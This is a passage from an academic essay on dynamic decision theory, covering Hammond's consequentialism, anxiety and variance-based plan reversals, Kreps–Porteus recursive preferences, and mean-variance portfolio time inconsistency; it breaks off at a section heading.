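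In Bradley and Stefánsson's own case, a benefactor can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, in which case the winner gets slightly less. She would accept the small loss and toss for the sake of fairness. But once the coin has landed, no chances remain to share out, and giving the good to the first person would bring slightly more benefit. If she expects to do that, she might as well skip the toss and give that person the good at the start. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that both people in the draw benefited from having a chance, whoever won, and that ignoring the result would take that benefit away. She therefore has a reason to honour the result, and can predict that she will.

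She violates tree consequentialism if a consequence includes only who gets the good, because her choice depends on an earlier event. If a consequence also includes the chances each person had, she satisfies the condition at least formally, but she must then describe the original one-off choice in the same detail.

Bradley and Stefánsson do not extend this defence to Allais's choices. An agent that has reached the choice between a sure million and a gamble on five million can eliminate all risk by taking the sure million. If it wants to avoid risk or future regret, it has the same reason to do so whether the branch it missed contained a million or nothing. So Bradley and Stefánsson give up *reduction*, the requirement that an agent rank plans in a tree as it ranks the one-off lotteries they amount to. Without reduction, an agent may prefer the gamble when it has to commit before any uncertainty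 resolves, and plan to take the sure million when it can choose later. Faria defends hope similarly, giving up reduction while keeping dynamic consistency.

### What never happened

A drawback of the borne-risk reply is that the agent's choice depends on prizes it can no longer win. If tails had paid nothing instead of 20, the variance-minding agent would take the 4 after heads, since the plan to take it is worth 1.8 and the plan to toss about 1.56. Two such agents could therefore face identical options and choose differently only because one of them had an earlier chance to win 20.

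People do sometimes care about unrealised branches. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, imagines someone about to leave a quarrel with a friend, Barbara, who would slam the door if Barbara would have started shouting had they stayed, and leave quietly if she would have remained calm. Hammond's requirement of consistency in subtrees excludes this preference, because Barbara's reaction lies on a branch that the person did not take. One can allow it by including what she would have done in the description of the consequence. The preference seems reasonable, partly because Barbara's readiness to shout is a fact about her now. Missing out on 20 in a fair coin toss reveals nothing about the present, so the example gives only limited support to the agent that cares about variance.

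It is also unclear where the tree begins. If the agent's tree starts with the first coin, it should toss after heads, but if the tree starts after heads, it should take the 4. Real agents have always run risks, and few of those risks had an obvious starting point. An agent that counts all of them needs a record of everything that might have happened to it, and an observer without that record cannot predict what it will do. If the agent may start the tree wherever it likes, Machina's rule allows either choice. Machina describes today's preference as an update of yesterday's, so the agent does not have to consult the whole record each time it chooses. But its choices still depend on the preference it started with, so the same problem arises for that first preference.

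Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, propose *weak consequentialism*, a condition that is weaker than tree consequentialism but still restricts the agent. One reason a missed prize might matter is that missing it brings disappointment or elation. But if the agent's favourite lottery from the start is still available and the agent has no new options, it has lost nothing it wanted. Under weak consequentialism, it should then still find that lottery acceptable.

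Weak consequentialism constrains the agent when two lotteries $p$ and $q$ tie for best. Suppose the agent can either take $p$ at once or enter a gamble that offers a choice between $p$ and $q$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives $q$. Entering the gamble and choosing $q$ guarantees $q$, so it is one of the best plans. If the agent reaches the later choice, $p$ must also be acceptable, because it tied for best at the start. So the plan to enter the gamble and choose $p$ if offered must be as good as the other two, although it yields a mixture of $p$ and $q$. Gul and Lantto prove that, for agents with continuous preferences that respect stochastic dominance (roughly, preferring lotteries that shift probability towards better prizes), weak consequentialism is equivalent to *betweenness*: an agent indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between each of them and any mixture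 of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and allows many of the choices that expected utility rules out.

The condition is also equivalent to being able to plan one branch at a time. Suppose someone finds two plans for Monday equally good: drive if it rains and cycle if it is sunny, or take the bus if it rains and walk if it is sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun should be just as good. If it isn't, they cannot decide what to do in the rain without also deciding what to do in the sun.

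Agents that dislike variance or entropy generally fail even this weaker test. The agent that dislikes variance values both a sure 3.75 and a coin toss for 10 or nothing at 3.75. It values an even mixture of them at about 3.73, because the mixture adds uncertainty about which of the two it will get. An entropy penalty also increases with this extra uncertainty. A penalty proportional to the probability of disaster does not, because the probability of disaster in the mixture is just the average of the probabilities in the two options.

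The mother fails the test in the opposite direction, because she strictly prefers the mixture to either certain outcome. Gul and Lantto suggest that such cases come from a concern for fairness when a prize cannot be divided, and may matter less to a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. This is a reasonable response to her case, but it doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about how variable its own winnings are.

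### Anxiety in an unrestricted domain

The ends of the tree could carry extended outcomes instead of amounts of money. Hammond has no objection to this in principle, since, as Perea notes, he wanted consequences to include everything the agent might care about. But if consequences include anxiety, many of the trees his proof needs cannot exist.

In the delayed gamble, let $\lambda$ be 10 after a calm day, and let $\mu$ be a coin toss for 24 or nothing after a day with 7.2 of anxiety. Let $\nu$ be 50 after a calm day. The derivation begins with a tree that gives the agent a 10 per cent chance of choosing between $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and otherwise gives it $\nu$. If the agent learns tomorrow whether it will get the choice, it faces about 7.2 of anxiety today whichever option it plans to take, so no branch can end in 10 or 50 after a calm day. The first step of the proof therefore requires an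 impossible tree, and the remaining steps depend on that tree.

The tree does exist if the chance move and the choice both come before the waiting starts. The proof then works, but it places no new constraint on the agent, because the agent already satisfies independence for mixtures that resolve before its anxiety begins.

Hammond's argument has a further problem even within a single tree. It attaches one fixed consequence, or one lottery over consequences, to each end, but the consequence also depends on what the agent believed it would do. An agent that takes the 10 gets it after a calm day if it always expected to take it, but after an anxious day if it was sure it would toss and changed its mind at the last moment.

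Hammond's 2022 version relaxes the domain slightly by letting the possible consequences differ between states of the world, as they must when an accident may kill the agent. This doesn't solve the problem, because the agent's decisions don't change the state in his decision trees, so the state cannot include anxiety caused by the agent's plans.

A defender of Hammond could ask the agent what it would do in the impossible trees, just as Dreier allows preferences about things one could never choose. This would save the proof but make it somewhat less appealing. The argument was attractive because it concerned behaviour, and agents cannot act in trees that cannot exist.

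The domain objection therefore shows that the theorem does not apply to the anxious agent. The agent already satisfies independence over extended outcomes, so a proof that it should would give it little reason to change its preferences. But the objection does not show that the agent will carry out its plans, because independence over extended outcomes governs how it ranks complete histories at one date, while carrying out a plan requires its rankings at two dates to agree.

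Perea helps to show which of Hammond's requirements causes the trouble when outcomes are only money. He distinguishes two meanings of the claim that only consequences matter. In the *utility-based* version, the agent assigns each consequence a utility and ranks its strategies by expected utility. In the *preference-based* version, its ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities each gives to the consequences. The utility-based version implies the preference-based one, but not vice versa. Perea's counterexample is a three-player game with imperfectly observed moves, in which a player satisfies the preference-based version although its strengths of preference between consequences are not additive and may even imply a cycle.

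The anxious agent is a simpler example of how the two versions differ, if one treats chance as the other player. At date 1 it ranks plans solely by the probabilities they give to amounts of money, because these determine both its expected winnings and its anxiety. It therefore satisfies the preference-based version, but it fails the utility-based one because its rankings violate independence over money. The everyday idea that only consequences matter is thus compatible with the agent's anxiety. Hammond derives expected utility only by also assuming that behaviour must be the same in every subtree.

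### Whether lotteries can be ends

Even where Hammond's theorem applies, calling the agent irrational requires a view about what it is trying to achieve. Instrumental rationality is the ability to take effective means to one's ends, whatever they are. An agent that dislikes variance might value low variance for its own sake, or it might want only money and treat caution as a way to pursue it under uncertainty.

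Suppose the agent values the shape of a lottery as an end in itself. If it cares about the lotteries still open, it should take the 4 after heads, because its earlier plan served an end it no longer has. If it cares about the lotteries it faced at the start, it should toss, and it makes no mistake by ignoring how the remaining options look on their own. Hammond's argument requires the agent both to choose the best option still open and to end up with what it would have chosen at the start. Each requirement fits one of these accounts of the agent's ends, but neither account supports both. An agent with both kinds of end would face a conflict and might have to compromise, but the conflict would not give it a reason to maximise expected utility.

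This defence permits even violations of dominance. The agent that dislikes variance takes a sure 10 over a coin toss for 10 or 60. If low variance is an end in itself, the agent is giving up a chance at a larger prize for something it wants, and hardly any general rule connects its preferences over lotteries with its preferences over prizes.

Now suppose that only outcomes are ends. Dominance is then easy to justify, and so is one criticism of the agent. Before the first coin lands, the agent may foresee that it will take the 4, and it would pay up to about 0.26 to bind itself to the toss. If it pays 0.2, it ends up with 0.2 less in every case than if it had tossed without binding itself, which is a failure by its own standards. But it can avoid this loss by tossing after heads, even though it would then rather take the 4. If lotteries are only means, it has no special reason to follow that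 preference, and neither option is clearly the better way to pursue money. The agent therefore needs to act differently in this tree, but it doesn't have to adopt preferences that satisfy independence.

An agent that minds anxiety fits the second case more naturally, because a bad day is something that happens to it. It can respect dominance over extended outcomes and still give something up to avoid such days. But Machina's reply is then less useful to it than to the mother. If she ignores the first toss, she takes back the fair chance she gave. In the delayed gamble, yesterday's anxiety is the same whichever option the agent takes at date 2, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer either one.

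## How a dislike of uncertainty reverses plans

At date 2 of the delayed gamble, the waiting is over and only the money matters. The toss has a mean of 12, so the agent tosses. A day earlier it preferred the other option, because the anxiety of waiting for the toss lowered the value of that plan to 4.8. The agent received no news in between, and its utility function did not change. The reversal also differs from that of an impatient person who plans to save and then spends, because both payoffs arrive at date 2.

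A dislike of uncertainty can also reverse a plan even if the agent has no feelings and doesn't have to wait for the outcome. An agent that scores lotteries by their mean and variance may change its plan after a coin lands, because part of the variance it counted beforehand came from the difference in average payoff between heads and tails, which no longer counts once the result is known.

### Feelings that pass

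Caplin and Leahy's two-period model starts from a *temporal lottery*, a description of a lottery together with the dates at which its uncertainty resolves. In the simplest case, the agent knows its first-period situation $z_1$ and faces a lottery $\ell$ over its second-period situation $z_2$. The model also needs a map from these physical facts to states of mind, which Caplin later described as a production function for inner states:

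$$s_1 = \phi_1(z_1, \ell), \qquad s_2 = \phi_2(z_1, z_2).$$

The agent's utility in the first period is

$$V_1 = u_1(s_1) + \mathbb{E}_\ell[u_2(s_2)].$$

The lottery affects this sum in two ways, by setting the probabilities in the average and by causing the first-period feeling. Once the second period begins, $u_1(s_1)$ is a constant, so the agent maximises only the rest of the sum and can therefore rank the options differently. Kreps and Porteus used an axiom to rule out such changes in their 1978 work on the timing of uncertainty, which Caplin and Leahy built on.

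In the delayed gamble, $\phi_1$ assigns no anxiety to the sure 10 and an anxiety of 7.2 to the toss. The reversal occurs for a range of numbers. With the same toss, the agent would plan to take any sure amount between 4.8 and 12 and then refuse it. With the sure amount at 10, the reversal occurs whenever the weight on variance is above about 0.014.

The forecast that causes the anxiety at date 1 may differ from what the agent later does. Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019), in *Incorporating belief-dependent motivation in games*, define a plan as an agent's beliefs about its own behaviour, and call the agent consistent if it carries the plan out. Earlier work in the same field had assumed that plans and behaviour coincide, which left no way to describe someone who planned one action and took another. If the agent in the delayed gamble gives probability $p$ to tossing the coin, its prospects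 at date 1 are worth

$$10 - 5.4p + 0.2p^2.$$

If the agent suspects, with 10 per cent probability, that it will toss, the value therefore falls from 10 to about 9.46, even though tossing would raise its expected winnings. An agent that is certain it will change its mind has the full 7.2 of anxiety, even if it sincerely wants to take the 10, so it would welcome a way to bind itself to that choice.

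Caplin and Leahy's example of such a device is a non-refundable ticket for a vacation. Here the feeling is pleasant, but it passes in the same way. Suppose the trip is worth 8, looking forward to it is worth 5, and the fare is 10. Well in advance, the whole package is worth 3. By the day of departure the looking forward is over, and a traveller with a refundable ticket would return it, because the trip is worth less than the fare. A traveller who foresaw this would have had nothing to look forward to. If the ticket is non-refundable, the fare is gone either way, so the traveller will go and can look forward to the trip in advance.

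Caplin calls time inconsistency a general feature of the model, and mentions people who pay to heighten their anticipation by betting on a favourite. His analysis of health scares suggests another example. In that analysis, a patient takes a preventive measure if the expected gain in health plus the reduction in fear is at least the cost. Suppose the measure costs 8 and lowers the chance of an illness from 10 to 5 per cent. If avoiding the illness is worth 100, the expected health gain is 5. If expecting to take the measure also reduces fear by 4, the total benefit is 9, so the patient books an appointment. But if the appointment falls after the fearful period, the patient then weighs only the health gain of 5 against the cost of 8, and cancels.

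Caplin and Leahy apply their theory to asset prices. Economists have long found it hard to explain why shares have returned so much more than safe assets, and why safe assets have returned so little. In Caplin and Leahy's example, an investor's first-period utility rises with the mean of the portfolio's payoff and falls with its variance. If people are anxious while they hold shares, they will demand a higher return on them. They will also accept a low return on safe assets, because holding those assets spares them the anxiety.

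The investor in this example chooses a portfolio once and then waits, so there is no later choice at which to reverse the plan. But the pleasure of anticipation, which rises with the mean payoff, could in principle prevent a reversal. It would have to be very strong in the delayed gamble, where the agent would plan from the outset to toss only if each expected unit of money brought more than 2.6 units of pleasure the day before.

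### Branches that vanish

Suppose an agent feels nothing while it waits, but at every date scores its remaining options by their mean payoff minus 0.05 times the variance. A coin toss pays 20 on tails. On heads, the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a second toss that pays 24 or 4.

Before the first toss, a plan to take the 10 on heads has a mean of 15 and a variance of 25, so it scores 13.75. A plan to gamble on heads has a mean of 17 and a variance of 59, so it scores 14.05, and the agent plans to gamble. After heads, the gamble has a mean of 14 and a variance of 100, so it scores 9, and the agent takes the 10 instead.

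The law of total variance shows where the change comes from. If $c$ is the result of the first coin, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(x \mid c)] + \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[x \mid c]).$$

The first term is the variance the agent expects to remain after the coin lands. The second is the variance between the branch means. If the agent plans to take the 10, the means are 20 and 10, and the variance between them is 25. If it plans to gamble, the means are 20 and 14, and the variance is 9. Gambling on heads therefore works partly as insurance against missing the 20, because it raises the mean of the unlucky branch. The insurance is worth 0.05 times 16, or 0.8, which is enough to make the gamble the better plan. After heads, only one branch remains, so the insurance no longer has any value to the agent.

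The same thing happened to the agent that planned to toss for 10 or nothing and then took the sure 4. In both cases the plan and the later choice disagree only if the missed prize is large, which here means that tails must pay more than 17. The agent can also become less cautious. Suppose tails pays nothing, and heads offers a choice between a sure 10 and a second toss for 24 or 6. Before the first toss, planning to take the 10 scores 3.75 and planning to gamble scores about 2.66, because the gamble's higher average widens the gap between heads and tails. After heads, the gamble scores 10.95 and the sure 10 scores 10, so the agent abandons its safe plan.

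This is a well-known difficulty in finance, where Harry Markowitz's 1952 theory of portfolios balances the mean of an investor's final wealth against its variance. Markowitz's investor chose once, but if the investor can trade repeatedly, the best strategy at one date is generally not the best at the next. *Naïve Markowitz Policies* (2022) attributes the inconsistency to the failure of the tower rule for variance. The rule says that today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation equals today's expectation. Variance breaks it because today's expectation of tomorrow's variance leaves out the variance between branches.

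*Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* (Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz, 2023) gives the formula for the strategy that is best as judged at the start. At each date, the investor puts an amount into risky assets proportional to the gap between its current wealth and a target that depends on its initial wealth. Suppose interest is zero and an investor can bet twice on a fair coin, each time either winning three times its stake or losing the stake. If it puts a weight of 0.05 on variance, the target is 15.625 above its initial wealth, and it should stake a fifth of the gap on each toss. It stakes 3.125 on the first toss, then 1.25 after a win or 3.75 after a loss.

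Once the first coin has landed, the investor would rather stake 2.5 whether it won or lost. The original plan bets less after a win and more after a loss because this narrows the gap in average final wealth between the two branches from 12.5 to 10. An investor that makes the first bet as planned and then reconsiders ends up with a strategy that scored 2.42 at the start, compared with 2.81 for the full plan. *Naïve Markowitz Policies* examines the extreme case of an investor that reconsiders continuously. The resulting strategy is inefficient from any starting date and level of wealth, meaning that some other strategy would give the same mean with less variance. Other work, from Basak and Chabakauri's *Dynamic Mean-Variance Asset Allocation* (2010) to *Equilibrium Portfolio Selection under Utility-Variance Analysis of Log Returns in Incomplete Markets* (2025), derives strategies for investors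 that take such reversals into account.

*Equilibrium for Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Linear–Quadratic Control under Constraint* (2017) distinguishes two sources of inconsistency in mean-variance problems: the variance term itself, and a trade-off between mean and variance that changes with the investor's wealth. An investor that becomes more cautious as it gets poorer therefore has a second reason to revise its plans. In the coin examples, the weight stays at 0.05, so the variance term alone causes the reversals.

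Variance is the mean of $x^2$ minus the square of the mean of $x$. The squared mean breaks the tower rule because, unlike the mean of $x^2$, it is not a plain average over branches. Other nonlinear functions of an expectation can break it too. De Gennaro Aquino, Desmettre and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium investment under dynamic preference uncertainty*, study an investor whose risk aversion changes over time. For each level of risk aversion the investor might end up with, they calculate the certain sum that it would then value as highly as its uncertain wealth. They combine these sums using another function, and the resulting criterion is inconsistent over time even though it has no variance penalty.

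Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also show how to make the original plan consistent. They describe the investor's state at each date by the whole probability distribution of wealth, instead of by current wealth. A decision is then a rule that sets a stake for every level of wealth at once. The standard method of working backwards from the last date applies again, and for an investor starting from a known sum it yields exactly the strategy that was best at the start. In the two-coin example, the agent after heads would still choose for a distribution that puts half the probability on a payment of 20.

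Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz treat this as a matter of information, but the investor already knows its own wealth. It has to keep caring about the wealth it might have had, as Machina's agent does when it counts risks it has already borne. That would be natural for a manager who has many accounts and wants to keep their results close together, because the other wealth levels would be those of real accounts. An investor with only one account needs some other reason to care about them.

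### Costs that are felt and scores that are not

In both kinds of reversal, the value an agent places on a plan earlier equals the value it expects to place on the plan later, minus an amount that only the earlier valuation includes.

| Example | Plan | Expected later value | Counted only earlier | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed gamble | Take the 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Delayed gamble | Toss | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
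| Two coins | Take the 10 on heads | 15 | 1.25 | 13.75 |
| Two coins | Gamble on heads | 14.5 | 0.45 | 14.05 |

Anxiety and variance both depend on the whole lottery, so the amount counted only in the earlier evaluation differs between plans. If it were the same for every plan, it could not reverse their ranking.

Yet each agent keeps its plan in the other's example. If the agent that only scores lotteries faces the delayed gamble, it values the toss at 4.8 on both dates, since the variance is still 144 when it chooses. It takes the 10 as planned. If the anxious agent faces the two coins after a day's wait, it values the plans at 14.05 and 13.75 the day before, just as the other agent does. After heads its anxiety is over, so it compares a mean of 14 with a sure 10 and gambles as planned.

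A reversal of the first kind therefore requires time to pass before the choice but no chance event, while the second kind requires a chance event and can happen without delay. Battigalli and colleagues draw a matching distinction between *periods*, which are long enough for feelings to matter, and the *stages* within a period, which follow one another quickly. Two coins tossed in successive stages can reverse the plan of an agent that scores lotteries by variance, but an anxious agent's plan reverses only if the agent has to wait for a period.

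They also distinguish *experience utility*, which includes the agent's feelings, from *decision utility*, which determines its choices. Anxiety belongs to experience utility, because a day spent anxious is part of the agent's life. If an agent feels nothing, its variance penalty can only belong to decision utility.

Some feelings affect decisions without lowering the agent's experienced utility. In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, Bob can accept an unfair offer that gives him 1 and Ann 3, or reject it and leave both with nothing. If he was certain of a fair offer of 2, his frustration is 1, and he rejects whenever his sensitivity to anger is above one third. If he has to wait a period and half the anger fades, he rejects only when his sensitivity is above two thirds. With a sensitivity of one half, he would therefore reject the offer immediately but accept it after the wait. This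 reversal also comes from a passing feeling, but here the feeling affects the choice less as it fades, whereas the anxiety in the delayed gamble doesn't affect the later choice even if it lingers.

The effect of a reversal also depends on whether uncertainty produces a feeling in the agent or only changes a score. In the two-coin example, taking the 10 after heads lowers the value of the agent's strategy from 14.05 to 13.75, whether or not the agent expected to do it. In the delayed gamble, an agent that foresees tossing has an anxious day and prospects worth 4.8. If it expects to take the 10 and then tosses, it has a calm day followed by a gamble with a mean of 12, which is better than anything it could have had if it had predicted its own behaviour accurately.

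## Uncertainty terms that leave plans consistent

The anxious agent abandons its plan because its anxiety at date 1 depends on what it will choose at date 2, and by date 2 that anxiety is over. This suggests checking whether today's uncertainty term depends on what the agent will choose later. If it doesn't, the term changes the value of every plan for tomorrow by the same amount, so it cannot affect which plan is best. If it does, the agent can still keep its plans, but only if the later choice affects today's value solely through how much the agent will value that choice when it makes it, and a higher value then always means a higher value today.

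Kreps and Porteus's theory of timing meets this weaker condition. Engineers also use rewards for knowing facts about the outside world in planning software, and these rewards meet the stronger condition.

### Kreps and Porteus's recursion

Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for agents that distinguish between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (1979), they analysed how such agents make sequential decisions. The original motive was planning. In an example from Faria, Anna has £50 for her next two dinners and a lottery ticket that will pay £50 or nothing. She would like a £50 steak tonight, but tomorrow's dinner costs £25 and she refuses to miss it, so she can have the steak only if the draw is this afternoon and she wins. Faria also applies the theory to people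 who have no practical reason for wanting to learn an outcome earlier or later.

In the simplest version all the money arrives at date 2. Let $v$ be the value the agent will place on its prospects at date 2, given any news it receives at date 1. Its value at date 1 is

$$V_1 = \mathbb{E}_1[W(v)],$$

where $W$ is an increasing function and the average runs over the possible news. If no news arrives at date 1, the agent already knows $v$, and $V_1$ is just $W(v)$.

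Suppose the agent's utility at date 2 equals the money it receives, and let $W(x) = x^2/24$. If the coin toss for 24 or nothing happens at date 1, with the payment still at date 2, then $v$ is either 24 or 0. The toss is worth the average of $W(24) = 24$ and $W(0) = 0$, which is 12. If the toss happens at date 2, as in the delayed gamble, $v$ is 12 for certain and the toss is worth $W(12) = 6$. The agent would give up about 29 per cent of the prize to have the toss at date 1 instead of date 2.

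An agent with any convex $W$ prefers early resolution, because the average of a convex function over several values is never below the function at their average. With this particular $W$, the early toss is worth more than the late one by the variance of the payoff divided by 24. An agent with a concave $W$ prefers late resolution. In Faria's example, the agent receives 5 now, a coin flip determines whether it gets another 10 later, and its final utility is the square root of the total. If $W$ squares that utility, an early flip is worth 10 and a late one 9.33. If $W$ takes the square root instead, the early flip is worth 1.732 and the late one 1.748.

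In the delayed gamble, the sure 10 is worth $W(10)$, or about 4.17, at date 1, and the toss is worth 6, so the agent plans to toss. At date 2 it compares 12 with 10 and tosses as planned. The plan and the later choice agree in any decision tree. Since $W$ is increasing, the option with the highest $v$ also has the highest $W(v)$. If news splits the tree into branches, the agent takes a plain average of $W(v)$ across them, so a better choice in one branch raises the total by an amount that doesn't depend on the other branches. This rules out the insurance against missing a prize of 20 that reversed the variance-minding agent's plan with the two coins.

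### The price of consistency

At date 2, an agent that takes money at face value is indifferent between the toss and a sure 12. The recursion therefore gives both a value of 6 at date 1, even though the agent spends the day waiting for a coin to land in one case and for a payment in the other. The anxious agent values the toss at 4.8 and the sure payment at 12. In Kreps and Porteus's theory, today's feeling can depend on tomorrow's lottery only through the lottery's value tomorrow.

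No other formula would remove this restriction. Suppose an agent will be indifferent between two options tomorrow but clearly prefers one of them today. If the preferred option is made slightly worse, for example by cutting the sure 12 to 11.9, the agent still prefers the sure amount today but will choose the toss tomorrow. An agent that keeps to its plans in every choice of this kind must therefore be indifferent today whenever it will be indifferent tomorrow.

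A recursive agent can still plan to take the 10, but only if it also prefers the 10 at date 2. Let its utility at date 2 be the square root of the money, and let $W$ square that utility. Then, at date 1, the sure 10 is worth 10, the late toss is worth 6, and a toss that lands at date 1 is worth 12.

| Agent | Sure 10, at date 1 | Late toss, at date 1 | Sure 10, at date 2 | Toss, at date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
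| Anxious | 10 | 4.8 | 10 | 12 |
| Recursive, face value | 4.17 | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| Recursive, square root | 10 | 6 | 3.16 | 2.45 |

The square-root agent's attitude to risk changes between date 1 and date 2. It would swap a coin that lands the same day for a sure 12 at date 1, but for a sure 6 at date 2. The agent looks anxious at date 1 because it would take a same-day toss over the 10 but refuses to wait for one. However, it still refuses the toss at date 2, when the wait is over.

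Epstein thinks this shift makes the theory a doubtful model of living with risk. In his example, a woman can have a lotto ticket or a safe sum. She prefers the ticket if the draw is two periods away, because she can savour the hope of winning, but the safe sum if the draw is only one period away. If she waits a period to choose, she should expect to take the safe sum, so she would rather commit to the ticket now. Kreps and Porteus's agents never want to commit, because they value a menu as highly as the best item on it. Epstein proves that if an agent expects to have the same attitude to one-period risks at every date, and also cares about timing, it must value commitment. The recursion avoids this only by letting the attitude to risk change with the calendar date, which he considers unnatural in many settings. He objects only to using the theory for anxiety and savouring, so his objection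 doesn't apply to the example of Anna and her steak.

The objection is strong for the delayed gamble. The recursion keeps the agent's plans consistent only by removing the conflict that made the agent anxious, in which a choice is good when the agent makes it but bad to anticipate.

### Giving up plan reduction

Hammond showed that his conditions on behaviour imply independence, so an agent that cares about timing has to break at least one of them unless its outcomes include the wait. Faria works out which one, using McClennen's similar list of three conditions: dynamic consistency, separability and *plan reduction*. Separability here means that the agent chooses at each point as it would if the tree began there. Plan reduction requires the agent to rank plans as it would rank the one-off lotteries they amount to, and Bradley and Stefánsson gave it up to defend Allais's choices.

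Kreps and Porteus's agent satisfies the first two. It solves a tree backwards from the last choices, so it settles what to do at each point before it considers how it might get there. Removing the earlier part of the tree therefore doesn't change what it chooses in the rest.

It violates plan reduction. In Faria's coin example, the early and late flips both give 5 now and then nothing on heads or 10 on tails. In a table with a row for each plan and columns for heads and tails, the two rows are identical, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. Yet the agent values them at 10 and 9.33. The difference comes from applying $W$ between one date and the next, which a table of final results does not show.

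Faria borrows a distinction from the economist Uzi Segal between applying independence one stage at a time and applying it to a whole tree after merging all its stages into one lottery. The recursive agent satisfies the stage-by-stage version. It fails the merged version, but merging the stages already assumes reduction.

Faria thinks reduction is the right condition to drop when people choose for themselves, because they have to live through the process. She finds reduction much more reasonable for a public official choosing on behalf of others. If the outcomes were extended, the two rows would differ and reduction could stay, but Faria makes time an explicit part of the theory to avoid extending them.

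### Pope and Selten's limit property

Pope and Selten have a more technical objection. They describe a choice by a pair $(p, \tau)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ and $\tau$ is the date at which the agent learns the outcome. They think timing should matter less as one outcome approaches certainty, since there is little reason to care when one hears a nearly certain result. They call this the *limit property*: as the probability of $x$ approaches 1, the value of the lottery approaches the value of having $x$ for sure, whatever $\tau$ is.

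They also attribute to Kreps and Porteus's theory a *modified expectation property*, by which the value of a lottery is a weighted average for each resolution date:

$$u(p,\tau) = \sum_x p(x)\,z(x,\tau).$$

An agent that cares about timing cannot have both properties. To prove this, take an outcome $x$ that is possible under $p$, and let $q_\varepsilon$ be the lottery that gives $x$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and otherwise runs $p$. The weighted average implies

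$$u(q_\varepsilon,\tau) = (1-\varepsilon)\,z(x,\tau) + \varepsilon\,u(p,\tau).$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the right-hand side approaches $z(x,\tau)$. By the limit property, the left-hand side approaches the value of a sure $x$, which doesn't involve $\tau$. So $z(x,\tau)$ is the same for every resolution date, and so is any weighted average of such terms. Pope and Selten conclude that the theory can make timing matter only by violating the limit property, and they regard this as a serious objection to the theory.

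The proof is correct, but the recursion does not have the linearity that they ascribe to it. Let the coin pay 24 with probability $r$ and nothing otherwise, and again let $W(x) = x^2/24$. If the coin lands early, the gamble is worth $24r$, which is linear in the probability. If it lands late, the gamble is worth $W(24r) = 24r^2$, which is not. The difference, $24r(1-r)$, is 6 for a fair coin, about 0.24 when the chance of winning is 99 per cent, and about 0.024 at 99.9 per cent. The agent therefore cares less about timing as the outcome approaches certainty, as Pope and Selten require. More generally, a late lottery is worth $W(\mathbb{E}[x])$ and an early one $\mathbb{E}[W(x)]$, and the two are equal when the outcome is certain.

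Changing the scale of utility would not make the objection work. A change of scale that keeps $24r$ linear can only stretch or shift the numbers, which leaves $24r^2$ curved. Kreps and Porteus's substitution axiom does imply the weaker claim that, among lotteries that resolve on the same date, the agent's ranking agrees with a weighted average, because $W$ preserves order. Each resolution date therefore has some scale on which values are linear, but the proof requires a single scale that works for all dates.

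This weaker property is still enough for another of their objections to succeed. Their patient with the nerve disease ranks an even mixture of two gambles below both of them. All three resolve on the same date, so the recursion must give the mixture a value between those of the two gambles. Caplin and Leahy's theory allows this ranking, but Kreps and Porteus's theory, applied to his states of health, does not.

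### Timing, risk and patience

Economists value the recursion partly because it lets them describe an agent's risk aversion separately from its willingness to shift consumption between dates. In ordinary expected utility, the curvature of one function determines both. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, ask whether a model can combine this separation with time consistency and with indifference to when risk resolves. Standard models cannot have all three properties when the agent may face any possible choice.

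Kreps and Porteus's agents are consistent, but if they are also indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved, the recursion reduces to expected utility and no longer separates risk aversion from willingness to shift consumption between dates. In the version most common in finance, due to Epstein, Stanley Zin and Philippe Weil, an agent prefers early resolution exactly when its relative risk aversion is greater than one divided by its elasticity of substitution, which measures that willingness. For example, an agent with a risk aversion of 10 and an elasticity of 1.5 prefers early resolution, because 10 is greater than two thirds. A modeller who sets these two parameters cannot choose the agent's attitude to timing separately.

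The implied preference for early resolution can be extreme. Kubler and colleagues cite a 2014 calculation by Epstein, Emmanuel Farhi and Tomasz Strzalecki, in which an agent with parameters typical of the field would give up about 30 per cent of its lifetime consumption to have all risk resolve early, even though it could not use the information. They also cite a 2022 experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer, who found that roughly 40 per cent of subjects were indifferent to when risk resolved. Across subjects, the amount they would pay for early resolution was negatively correlated with the amount the model predicted from their other preferences.

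Selden and Stux proposed an alternative model in 1978 that keeps the separation and the indifference to timing. For each future date, the agent calculates the certain level of consumption it would accept today in place of the uncertain one, and adds up the discounted utilities of those certain amounts. But the agent may not follow its plans, because the certain amounts are nonlinear functions of an expectation, and it recalculates them after some branches have disappeared. The tower rule fails here in the same way as it does for variance.

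Kubler and colleagues find a special case in which the model is consistent. An investor with constant relative risk aversion and a constant elasticity of substitution keeps to its plan exactly when the best portfolio offers the same certainty-equivalent return at every point the investor could reach on a given date. This holds, for example, if the distribution of returns never depends on past events. The investor then consumes the same share of its wealth whatever its past returns, and has no reason to revise its plan. A Kreps–Porteus investor with the same attitudes to risk and time makes identical choices in this market, even if it would pay a great deal to have uncertainty resolved early, because the market never offers the same consumption with earlier resolution.

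Where the condition fails, the welfare loss from inconsistency may still be small. In simulations with a risk aversion of 10, Kubler and colleagues found a loss of about 1 per cent for elasticities between 0.5 and 0.75, and about 4 per cent for an elasticity of 1.5.

An agent that values its own uncertainty partly escapes the conflict, because it does not want to be indifferent to timing. But in the finance version of the recursion, an agent's attitudes to risk and time determine how much it minds waiting, so two agents who share both attitudes must also be equally anxious.

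### Rewards for knowing about the world

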